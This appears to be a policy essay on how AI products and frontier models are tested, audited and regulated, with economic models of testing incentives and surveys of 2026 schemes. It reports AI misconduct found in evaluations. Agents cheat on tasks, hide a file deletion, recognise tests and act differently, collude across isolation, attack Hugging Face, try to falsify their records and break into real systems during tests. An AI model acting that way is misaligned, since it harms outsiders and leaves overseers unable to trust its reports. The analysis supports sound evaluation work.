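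Most of this disruption happened because the decision was sudden. A scheduled test would have come before customers depended on the models, and a narrower order might have let Anthropic keep serving most customers. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how much a predictable testing requirement would slow adoption. Testing before release might even prevent some withdrawals by revealing concerns earlier, but it could not prevent all of them, because officials may learn something alarming about a model after it has passed.

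### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, after the model failed internal safety tests, though no law required it to. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards for alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

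OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, two to seven weeks after the cancelled model would have come out. Until then, customers could still use OpenAI's earlier models. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Astra second among all models in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

Only part of the delay should be attributed to testing. If a good model waits a month for its results, the test has delayed its users by a month. If a model fails because it deceives people, its users have lost only the chance to use a deceptive model, and the delay comes from the time it takes to build a better one. A buyer who knew about the fault might have refused the model anyway. Still, OpenAI (2026) wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, so good models probably wait longer too. Estimating how much the tests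 slow adoption would require data on how long the models that pass have to wait.

### Waymo's permits and its freeway ban

Waymo's driverless taxi business has grown large even though California requires permits. In November 2026 it was providing more than half a million rides a week across its American cities, according to Fortune (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Permits are therefore compatible with rapid adoption. But we can't tell from Waymo's growth alone whether, without permits, it would have grown faster or expanded too early and had an accident that turned the public against it.

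On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. The cars could still carry passengers on city streets, so most of the service continued. California's order was much less disruptive than the order to Anthropic, partly because a regulator can separate freeways from city streets more easily than it can separate the dangerous uses of a general-purpose model from the harmless ones.

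Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, which California had no power to require. Passengers in other states lost freeway rides because of the cars' behaviour and Waymo's response to it. A stricter test on closed roads might have found the fault before passengers depended on the service, but it would have delayed the launch.

The ban may also reduce safety. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that holds on freeways, passengers who switch to human drivers during the ban face a higher risk of injury. But the figure is an average over all of Waymo's driving, and the cars that drove into the construction site were in a situation that is rare in those miles.

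## Can the same tests serve buyers and public safety?

Waymo's passengers and other road users want roughly the same thing from a test of its cars, because a crash can injure either. With other AI products, buyers and the public may need quite different tests. Suppose a bank is considering an AI agent that reads complaints about card payments, looks up customers' accounts and issues refunds. The bank wants to know how often the agent would refund the wrong amount, and whether it might show one customer's data to another. It also wants to know whether a fraudster could make the agent ignore the refund limit by hiding instructions in a complaint, a trick called prompt injection.

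The government is more concerned with the model the agent runs on. It wants to know whether the model could escape its developer's control, damage the computers of people who have never dealt with the bank, or help someone make a chemical weapon.

| What a test could measure | Importance to the bank | Importance to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the bank's own complaints | High | Low |
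| Leaks of customers' data | High | Moderate |
| Resistance to prompt injection | High | High |
| Cheating on tasks and exceeding its authority | High | High |
| Damage to outsiders' computers | Moderate, mostly if the bank is liable | High |
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Low | High |
| Escape from its developer's control | Low | High |

Governments need some tests that a bank would never commission. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating outside those companies' control. Such a loss of control would harm the bank too, but the assessment would not help it choose an AI agent to handle refunds.

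The bank and the government may even want opposite results from the same test. If a model scores high on finding weaknesses in software, the bank has a reason to buy it, because it could help the bank's security team repair its systems. The government has a reason to worry, because the model could also help criminals attack those systems.

They may also need tests of different versions of a model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that evaluators normally test a model's hacking ability without the safeguards that customers get. Such a test shows what the model could do if somebody got around the safeguards. The bank would buy the model with its safeguards on, so it needs to know how that version behaves, including how often the safeguards block legitimate work.

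### Cheating and exceeding authority

Both the bank and the government want to know whether an agent does its work honestly and stays within its limits. The bank would lose customers if its agent met a target by closing complaints without reading them. The same tendency worries the government because a more capable agent might evade the people trying to supervise it.

Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched a public record of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the task's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect.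 One agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
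| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These differences are large enough to affect a bank's choice. The bank could not simply pick a developer it trusts, because Google's models alone range from 8% to 63%.

The scores are harder to apply to the bank's work. Each is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, almost the same as Claude Fable 5.2. A model that cheated occasionally in every scenario could get the same score. The bank would want to know which kind of model it was buying, and whether any of the scenarios resembled issuing refunds.

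Gray Swan also tests how well models resist attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. In the chemical test, a single attempt got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time and past Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% of the time. A bank can accept a 1.4% error rate if it can correct the mistakes later, but a government has to be stricter because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 on Astra would have about an even chance of getting through. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may ban a user who keeps trying, but a low failure rate per attempt can still leave a serious risk.

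Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. This makes the results harder to manipulate, but it also prevents the bank from checking whether the questions are sensible.

Cheating extends beyond the models at the bottom of Gray Swan's table. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in a set of British cybersecurity tests took banned shortcuts. When asked about it afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had not prompted any of them to cheat. It used another AI model to search the records for cheating, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases.

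Cheating also makes other test results less reliable. NIST describes agents that solved a task by finding information they would not have had in the real situation the test was meant to imitate, so their scores overstated their skill. Anyone who relies on such a test, whether to choose an agent to buy or to decide if one is dangerous, therefore benefits when someone checks for cheating.

### How Singapore tested finished products

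Somebody has to test the finished product, because a model's low cheating rate does not show that a bank's refund agent works. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* warns that a model that ranks high on a public leaderboard may still fail once it is connected to a company's own data and safeguards.

Singapore organised such tests in 2025. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), brought together 17 organisations that built or deployed AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms (*Assurance Pilot Main Report*, 2025). About half of the 33 were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Britain, Germany and the United States. The deployers included banks, a hospital and an airport. Testers had to come from outside the organisation whose application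 they tested, and had to test what the application did rather than the company's procedures.

Each deployer decided which risks mattered most. Inaccuracy came up in 15 of the 17 cases, unsafe content and breaches of the rules for a particular use in nine each, and security and improper disclosure of data in only three each. None of the categories covered weapons or loss of control. This was partly by design, because the organisers wanted to study reliability, and a company that builds on somebody else's model is poorly placed to test it for dangerous abilities. But the results are also a reasonable indication of what deployers test when they can choose.

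Changi General Hospital had a product much like the note summariser. It extracts facts from medical reports and recommends follow-up for each patient. The testing firm Softserve compared its recommendations with a medical expert's. Softserve also checked separately whether the product had extracted the right facts, and whether those facts led to the right recommendation under the medical guidelines. This helps because a product can reach the right recommendation from the wrong facts by luck. A general score for summary quality might not reveal the wrong facts, since it may give every fact equal weight, whereas a wrong number of polyps in a colonoscopy report can make the whole summary useless.

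Two firms tested a chatbot for travellers at Changi Airport. One sent it thousands of hostile messages, and the other simulated different kinds of traveller. They also measured how often the chatbot refused questions it should have answered. This matters to an airport because a chatbot that refuses everything is useless to travellers, but a test designed only for public safety could count every refusal as a success.

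In 13 of the 17 cases, the testers struggled to find or create suitable test data. Real records were scarce or confidential, and experts had to label them with the right answers. Some applications also gave different answers to the same question, which made the results hard to repeat. Fourteen testers used a language model to judge the answers because people were too slow and expensive. The judging model could also be wrong, so most of these testers had people check it.

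Most tests, like the hospital's check of 300 summaries, used a few hundred cases, which is too few to find rare faults. Catching a one-in-10,000 fault with 99.99% confidence would require about 92,000 cases. Even specialists can underestimate how many they need. In a guest article in the pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI put the number at about 10,000, which would give only a 63% chance of seeing the fault at all.

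Many of the tests took only 50 to 100 hours of work in total, spread over two to four weeks. But the organisers did not ask for the results. The pilot therefore showed that outsiders could test real applications with a moderate amount of work, but it did not show that the applications were good or that testing increased their use. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, so their deployers had not waited for an outside test before adopting AI.

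Singapore has since extended the work to risks that matter to governments as well as buyers. MLex's *Singapore announces global AI-assurance sandbox* (2025) reports that the pilot's successor added AI agents, data leaks and prompt injection. CSA's *AI Agents* describes a separate four-month trial with Google, in which government agencies tried out agents that operate a computer as a person would, in three uses with different levels of risk. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* gives companies methods for testing an application for five risks before launch, and advice on what score is good enough. The pilot's participants had asked for a way to accredit testers, and AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* lists a new accreditation programme among Singapore's announcements.

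### Why buyers pay for too little safety testing

At £100 an hour, a test like those in Singapore would cost a bank £5,000 to £10,000. Many banks would pay that to protect themselves, but they have much less reason to pay for a test that mostly protects other people.

Suppose a test costs £50,000 and would remove a 1% chance of a serious failure. The failure would cost the bank £1 million and other people £9 million, perhaps because the agent damages other companies' systems. The test is worth

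0.01 × £1 million = £10,000 to the bank, and

0.01 × £10 million = £100,000 to everyone together.

The bank will not pay £50,000 for something worth £10,000 to it, even though people as a whole would be £50,000 better off if it did.

The bank knows the risk exactly, unlike the buyers in Akerlof's used-car market, and still turns down the test, so giving it better information would not help.

The bank might pay for some testing. If a £3,000 test removed two-fifths of the risk, it would save the bank £4,000 on average, so the bank would buy it. The £50,000 test would then save the bank only another £6,000, so the bank wouldn't buy it, even though the remaining risk would cost everyone together £60,000 on average. Buyers can therefore be expected to pay for basic safety tests, but not for the more thorough ones that the public needs.

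Banks could also share the expense. If ten banks used the same agent and one test covered them all, each would pay £5,000 for a benefit worth £10,000. Each bank would prefer to let the other nine pay, but the developer could avoid this by paying for the test and including the expense in the agent's price. This works less well when more of the harm falls on outsiders. If the failure would cost each bank only £100,000, the test would be worth £1,000 to each, and the developer would need more than 50 banks. If the danger is that a stranger uses the underlying model to make a weapon, the test may be worth almost nothing to any bank, so even hundreds of them might not pay for it.

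Making companies pay for the harm they cause would help, up to a point. A developer that had to cover the full £10 million would value the test at £100,000 and buy it. A small developer with only £3 million could lose no more than that, so it would value the test at £30,000 and would not buy it. No company could pay for the worst harms that governments fear. If a government wants tests for those, it will probably have to fund them or require them by law.

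### The evaluation gap

Paying for more tests is worthwhile only if the tests work. The International AI Safety Report 2026, prepared by more than 100 experts with the support of over 30 countries and international bodies, found that present methods often fail to predict how AI performs in real use. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) summarises two ways this can happen. A model's test results may be inflated, or the test may differ too much from the real world. For instance, a bank's AI refund agent might do well on neatly typed complaints but badly on those from customers who assume the bank remembers an earlier phone call.

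A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time when it does not think it is being tested. It will misbehave in 0.5% of tests and, if it never mistakes real work for a test, in 5% of real cases. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 0.5% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%.

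Tiedrich wants governments and developers to close this gap quickly, and expects several benefits. If people knew where AI was reliable, they would trust its appropriate use more, which would support wider adoption of secure applications. Governments could decide faster and with more confidence. Better evaluations might also lower the cost of running AI, even if they were compulsory in some countries and voluntary in others.

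Much of this is plausible, although better tests would also drive customers away from some overrated products. In the Singapore pilot, testers had to find or create suitable data for almost every application, which suggests that learning how AI performs in each setting will take a lot of work.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluator METR, examined how well Anthropic supported its claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against its intentions was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training.

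The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The favourable conclusion could become false when Anthropic builds a more capable model, and the company's methods might not reveal the change. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A bank or a minister who read only the public version would probably have been too optimistic.

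Jurkovic and colleagues called the review "relatively lightweight" because they had seen only the internal version of the report, not the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and asked for only minor changes.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, in November, but could publish less of what it saw. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed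 the threshold meant to give early warning.

This has little to do with whether an agent refunds the right amount, so the bank could reasonably ignore both reviews when choosing a product. The government does need this kind of assessment, and it has to accept METR's judgement on evidence that the public cannot see.

### Tests that harmed outsiders

The break-ins of summer 2026 happened while companies were testing their models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, which is especially worrying because evaluators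 rely on those records to find out what an agent did.

In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, its models broke into real systems during a test designed by an outside partner. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and missed an incident from January 2026, which it discovered only in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

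The UK's AISI, a government tester, had a similar problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the institute's 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its normal practice at the time. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents running on OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions online.

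Testing can therefore harm people who have no part in it, just as the product can. Suppose the £50,000 test had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing £10 million of damage to outsiders. This would raise its real cost by £10,000 to £60,000, which is still less than the £100,000 the test is worth to everyone together. But if the evaluator did not have to compensate the victims, it would have too little reason to pay for secure test systems.

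### False confidence or a reason to invest

Critics of current tests can argue that weak ones are worse than none because they create false confidence. Suppose the refund agent has a 10% chance of having a serious flaw, and an agent without the flaw always passes the test. If the test catches 90% of flawed agents, a pass reduces the chance of a flaw to about 1%. If it catches only 20%, a pass reduces the chance only to about 8%. A bank that mistakes the weak test for the good one might stop checking refunds by hand, and its customers could end up worse off than if nobody had tested the agent. Visitors who took TRUSTe's privacy seal as evidence that a website was trustworthy made a similar mistake.

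Supporters can reply that the failures of 2026 were found because people tested models and examined the results, and that some practices have since improved. UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI invited METR's investigators back twice after they raised questions about the data they had seen, and gave them a fuller set of records. Without the tests, similar behaviour might first have appeared in a customer's systems. That is uncertain, because Anthropic's models were running without their usual safeguards on tasks that involved hacking, and an agent that handles refunds would have fewer opportunities to break into other systems.

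Both sides have a point, because a weak test can give good evidence that a model has a flaw, but not that it has none. In the example, an agent that fails the weak test certainly has the flaw, while one that passes is only slightly safer than an untested one. The bank could reasonably reject a model that cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs, but it should not stop checking refunds just because another model cheated in fewer than 1% of them. Similarly, a government should be more alarmed if METR finds a serious risk than reassured if METR finds none.

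More money could make passing a test more meaningful if it paid for larger tests, tests that are harder for models to recognise, and systems that keep agents off the internet. Evaluators could also compare test results with how the same products do a year later, to learn which tests predict performance in real use. Singapore's 17 applications would have been a good place to start because nearly all were already in use, but the organisers would have had to collect the later results.

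## Should testing be voluntary or required, and who should do it?

Buyers will pay for some tests, but not for every test that would protect other people. A government that wants more testing can do it itself, require it, or persuade developers to volunteer. Britain, the United States and the European Union have made different choices, and several American states have made their own.

| Scheme | Who tests or checks | What they look at | When | Who pays | After a bad result |
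|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Government staff | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | When a developer gives access | Taxpayers | The developer decides what to do |
| US federal review | Federal agencies | Mainly hacking ability | Up to 30 days before early release | Taxpayers | The order creates no licence to refuse |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | Model safety and controls | No deadline for finishing | Usually the company | No legal penalty |
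| California and New York laws | Mostly the developer | Catastrophic risks | Before release | The developer | Fines for breaking the law, but not for failing a test |
| Illinois law | An independent auditor | Whether the developer meets its safety duties | Yearly from 2028 | The developer | Fines for breaking the law |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Usually the developer, sometimes an outside body | Accuracy, data, human oversight and other requirements | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The developer | The product stays off the market |
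| EU rules for general-purpose models | The developer, with checks by the Commission | Serious risks, for the most capable models | Before and after release | Each pays for its own tests | The Commission can restrict sales or impose fines |

Nobody seems to have measured how any of these schemes affects adoption. Several have barely begun, and most of the others cover so few developers that researchers would struggle to find a comparison group.

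### Britain

Britain has separate arrangements for the most capable models and for ordinary products. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but only with the developers' consent. *Guardrails for growth*, a paper by MPs, proposes changing that consent requirement.

Ministers are relying on private firms to test products like the hospital's note summariser. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 firms in the British AI assurance market. Their gross value added, roughly their sales minus what they buy from other businesses, was £1.01 billion in 2024. If barriers to AI adoption are removed, the government expects this to pass £18.8 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 30% a year. The forecast assumes that adoption creates demand for assurance, so it isn't evidence that assurance leads to adoption.

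The government admits that the quality of these firms' work is unclear. It cites a report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measurements that could cause harm. The hospital could therefore face a second market for lemons, in which it cannot tell a good tester from a bad one. The government considered three remedies:

- Professional bodies could certify or register individual testers who have the right skills.
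- Certifiers could give a quality mark to a testing process, such as a method of auditing for bias.
- The national accreditation service, UKAS, could confirm that a testing firm is competent and impartial.

The government chose to start with individual testers. Certifying a process can be slow. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, it took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the price. A quality mark could also give the false impression that experts agree on a method. Accreditation needs technical standards, and few exist yet. None of the three approaches would cover the summariser itself, because the government left certifying AI products out of its plan.

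A consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT, began the work in June 2026. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists its tasks for the first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills testers need, and a list of the information they need from clients. Certification of testers would come later. The government also promised £11 million for new testing methods.

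Burnham hopes to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to secure the international agreement he proposed in November, the Manchester Compact. Shared tests under the Compact would weaken Reynolds's objection to Britain acting alone.

### The United States government

American federal policy has changed direction several times. President Biden ordered frontier developers to share safety test results with the government. President Trump, who had called the requirement a threat to innovation, rescinded the order within hours of returning to office (Loesel, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, 2026). Yet by May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation review their models before release (techyes, *Trump ai executive order*, 2026).

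On 2 June Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It required officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide what score would make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

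The length of the review was a compromise. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to TechTarget (2026). Trump had also postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's lead in technology (PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026)).

Ten days after signing the voluntary order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had in effect made approval compulsory. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) said the administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. The newsletter Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier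 AI model disappear*, called the result "the worst version" of a licensing system because officials acted arbitrarily and after release.

This arrangement suits neither safety nor adoption very well. The hacking test may have to stay secret, but the government could publish how long a review takes, on what grounds it can ask for changes, and how a company can appeal. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026), in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, warned that the review could delay access for companies that rely on frontier models. A bank can plan around a 30-day wait only if it knows the rules in advance. American medical-device firms got faster approvals once they knew what the regulator wanted, and AI developers might too.

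On 29 September SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a separate voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also promised to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the auditor reported nothing for a year.

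### American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Developers design their own practices, and state bodies can check their claims. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explains that the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy, because acting too early could entrench bad rules while waiting could leave people unprotected. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same template. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), whereas California gives them 15 days.

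Illinois copied the template and added an audit requirement. From 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have proven competence in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Such standards exist for company accounts but are still developing for AI, so it is not yet clear what auditors will have to follow in 2028.

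The audit examines whether the developer meets the law's requirements for its safety framework, which the developer writes itself. A developer might therefore pass by promising little and doing what it promised. Breaking the law carries a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue. Bad publicity may matter more than the fine, since the law also sets rules for publishing audit results.

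Similar state laws are also easier for developers to follow than differing ones. A developer can write one framework for all three states, and the Illinois audit adds one task without conflicting with the other states' rules. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared template as a route to a national standard, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism".

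### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the most demanding of these laws on paper. Before selling a high-risk system, a developer must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, the developer does this assessment itself. An outside body must be involved for some biometric systems, and for products such as many medical devices that already need an outside check under other laws. The Act therefore often requires testing without requiring an independent tester. METR's reviews of Anthropic are independent, but they are voluntary.

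The EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Like the pause that companies requested in 2025, the extra time will help only if the EU uses it to publish the missing technical standards.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models did start on time, in August 2026. It can now evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois.

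### The case for voluntary testing

Voluntary testing can lead most developers to test their products if buyers notice who has refused. Suppose five summarisers are worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to a hospital, and only their developers know which is which. Without tests, each sells for the average value, 60. If a free and perfectly accurate test becomes available, the developer of the best summariser takes it and charges 100. The average value of the other four is now 50, so the developer of the one worth 80 takes the test too. This continues until only the worst summariser is untested.

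If the test costs 15, the process stops a little earlier. The summarisers worth 40 and 20 stay untested and sell for 30 each, because the developer of the better one would keep only 25 after paying for the test. Even so, the hospital learns nearly everything it needs without a law, provided it notices when a product lacks a test result and is suspicious of the reason. A hospital's purchasing department might do this, but members of the public rarely look for test results.

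Voluntary tests are also easier to change. Evaluators have to replace a test when models learn to recognise it, and they can do so in a week if the old test isn't written into law. Developers know their models best, and they may speak more freely to an outsider who cannot fine them. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations, outside reviews of the company's methods, and experts trying the model on real tasks. A regulator could require all of this, but a company worried about penalties might send lawyers rather than engineers to meet the evaluators.

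The voluntary approach has produced some real scrutiny. METR published sharp criticism of Anthropic's risk report, though no law required Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two more evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The company says it cannot publish everything about its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the evidence to outsiders who can report their conclusions.

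### The case for requiring tests

Developers volunteer to have their products tested when buyers would pay less for untested ones. But a hospital has little reason to pay less for a product because it hasn't been tested for dangers to strangers, so a developer that refuses to test for those dangers loses few sales.

Competition can also stop developers from running tests they want to run. Suppose two rival developers are each deciding whether to spend a month and £10 million on testing. Each test makes an industry scandal less likely, which is worth £15 million to each of them. But a developer that tests alone loses £40 million of sales to its rival during that month.

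| | Rival tests | Rival does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | Gains £20 million | Loses £35 million |
| Developer does not test | Gains £55 million | Gains nothing |

Each developer does better by not testing, whatever its rival does, so neither tests. A law that made both test would leave each £20 million better off. This is one reason a company might sincerely want such a law, as Amodei said he did in San Francisco. Vance suspected that established companies ask for rules to keep out competitors, and a company may have both motives.

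Companies can also withdraw from voluntary arrangements. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Meta disbanded its responsible-AI team, Microsoft closed its ethics and society division, and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety teams under commercial pressure. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

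Voluntary testing also leaves the developer free to ignore the result, and a better test would not fix that. Torchbearer Community, a campaign group, argues in *Evaluating AI Capabilities* that even perfectly reliable warnings matter only if somebody has to act on them. That is a little too strong, because OpenAI cancelled a model that had failed its own tests, and a published warning can influence buyers. Still, someone other than the developer needs the power to delay a model that could do severe and irreversible harm.

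The case for voluntary testing is fairly strong for tests of accuracy on a hospital's own wards, because the hospital can refuse to buy an untested product, but it is weak for tests of whether a model could help people build weapons. A government could require only the tests for weapons risk, and only from the few developers whose models might be dangerous, and leave other testing to buyers. The required tests would still have to work, because if the government wrote a weak test into law, developers could cite a pass as proof that they had done enough.

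### When a company pays its own auditor

How well a testing requirement works depends on who carries out the tests, and a company that chooses and pays its auditor has some influence over the findings. Suppose an auditor expects to make £5 million in profit from a client over the coming years. If it reports a serious fault, it has a 50% chance of losing the client, so it loses £2.5 million on average. If it hides the fault, it has a 10% chance of being found out and losing £10 million in fines and business, so it loses £1 million on average. An auditor that cared only about money would therefore hide the fault.

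The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result does not remove this temptation, because the auditor still fears losing next year's contract. A regulator could remove it by choosing the auditor and fixing its term. The regulator could also recheck more audits, which would raise the chance of catching a dishonest one. In the example, the auditor would do better by being honest once that chance was above 25%.

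Pollution auditing provides good evidence that such changes work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories, chosen at random, had auditors randomly assigned to them. A central fund paid these auditors, other inspectors rechecked some of their readings, and later their pay depended partly on accuracy. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment cannot show which change mattered most. An AI audit would also be harder to recheck than a smoke reading, because two competent evaluators may disagree about how dangerous a model is.

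### The dispute over evaluators' independence

METR avoids this problem by refusing money from frontier developers. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that in September some White House officials and AI executives thought existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. An Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

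Critics also objected to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of AI safety research. An evaluator with friends at OpenAI might play down a danger, while one whose donors fear human extinction might exaggerate it. Neither complaint shows that any particular finding was wrong.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out what would make evaluators working inside companies credible. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed it, including Arvind Narayanan and Vinh Nguyen. Under its conditions, companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or reward them for particular findings. Companies should use several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should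 keep their funding even if they embarrass a company, and should be protected from retaliatory lawsuits. Companies could remove sensitive material before publication, but only for a limited time and for specific reasons such as security and privacy.

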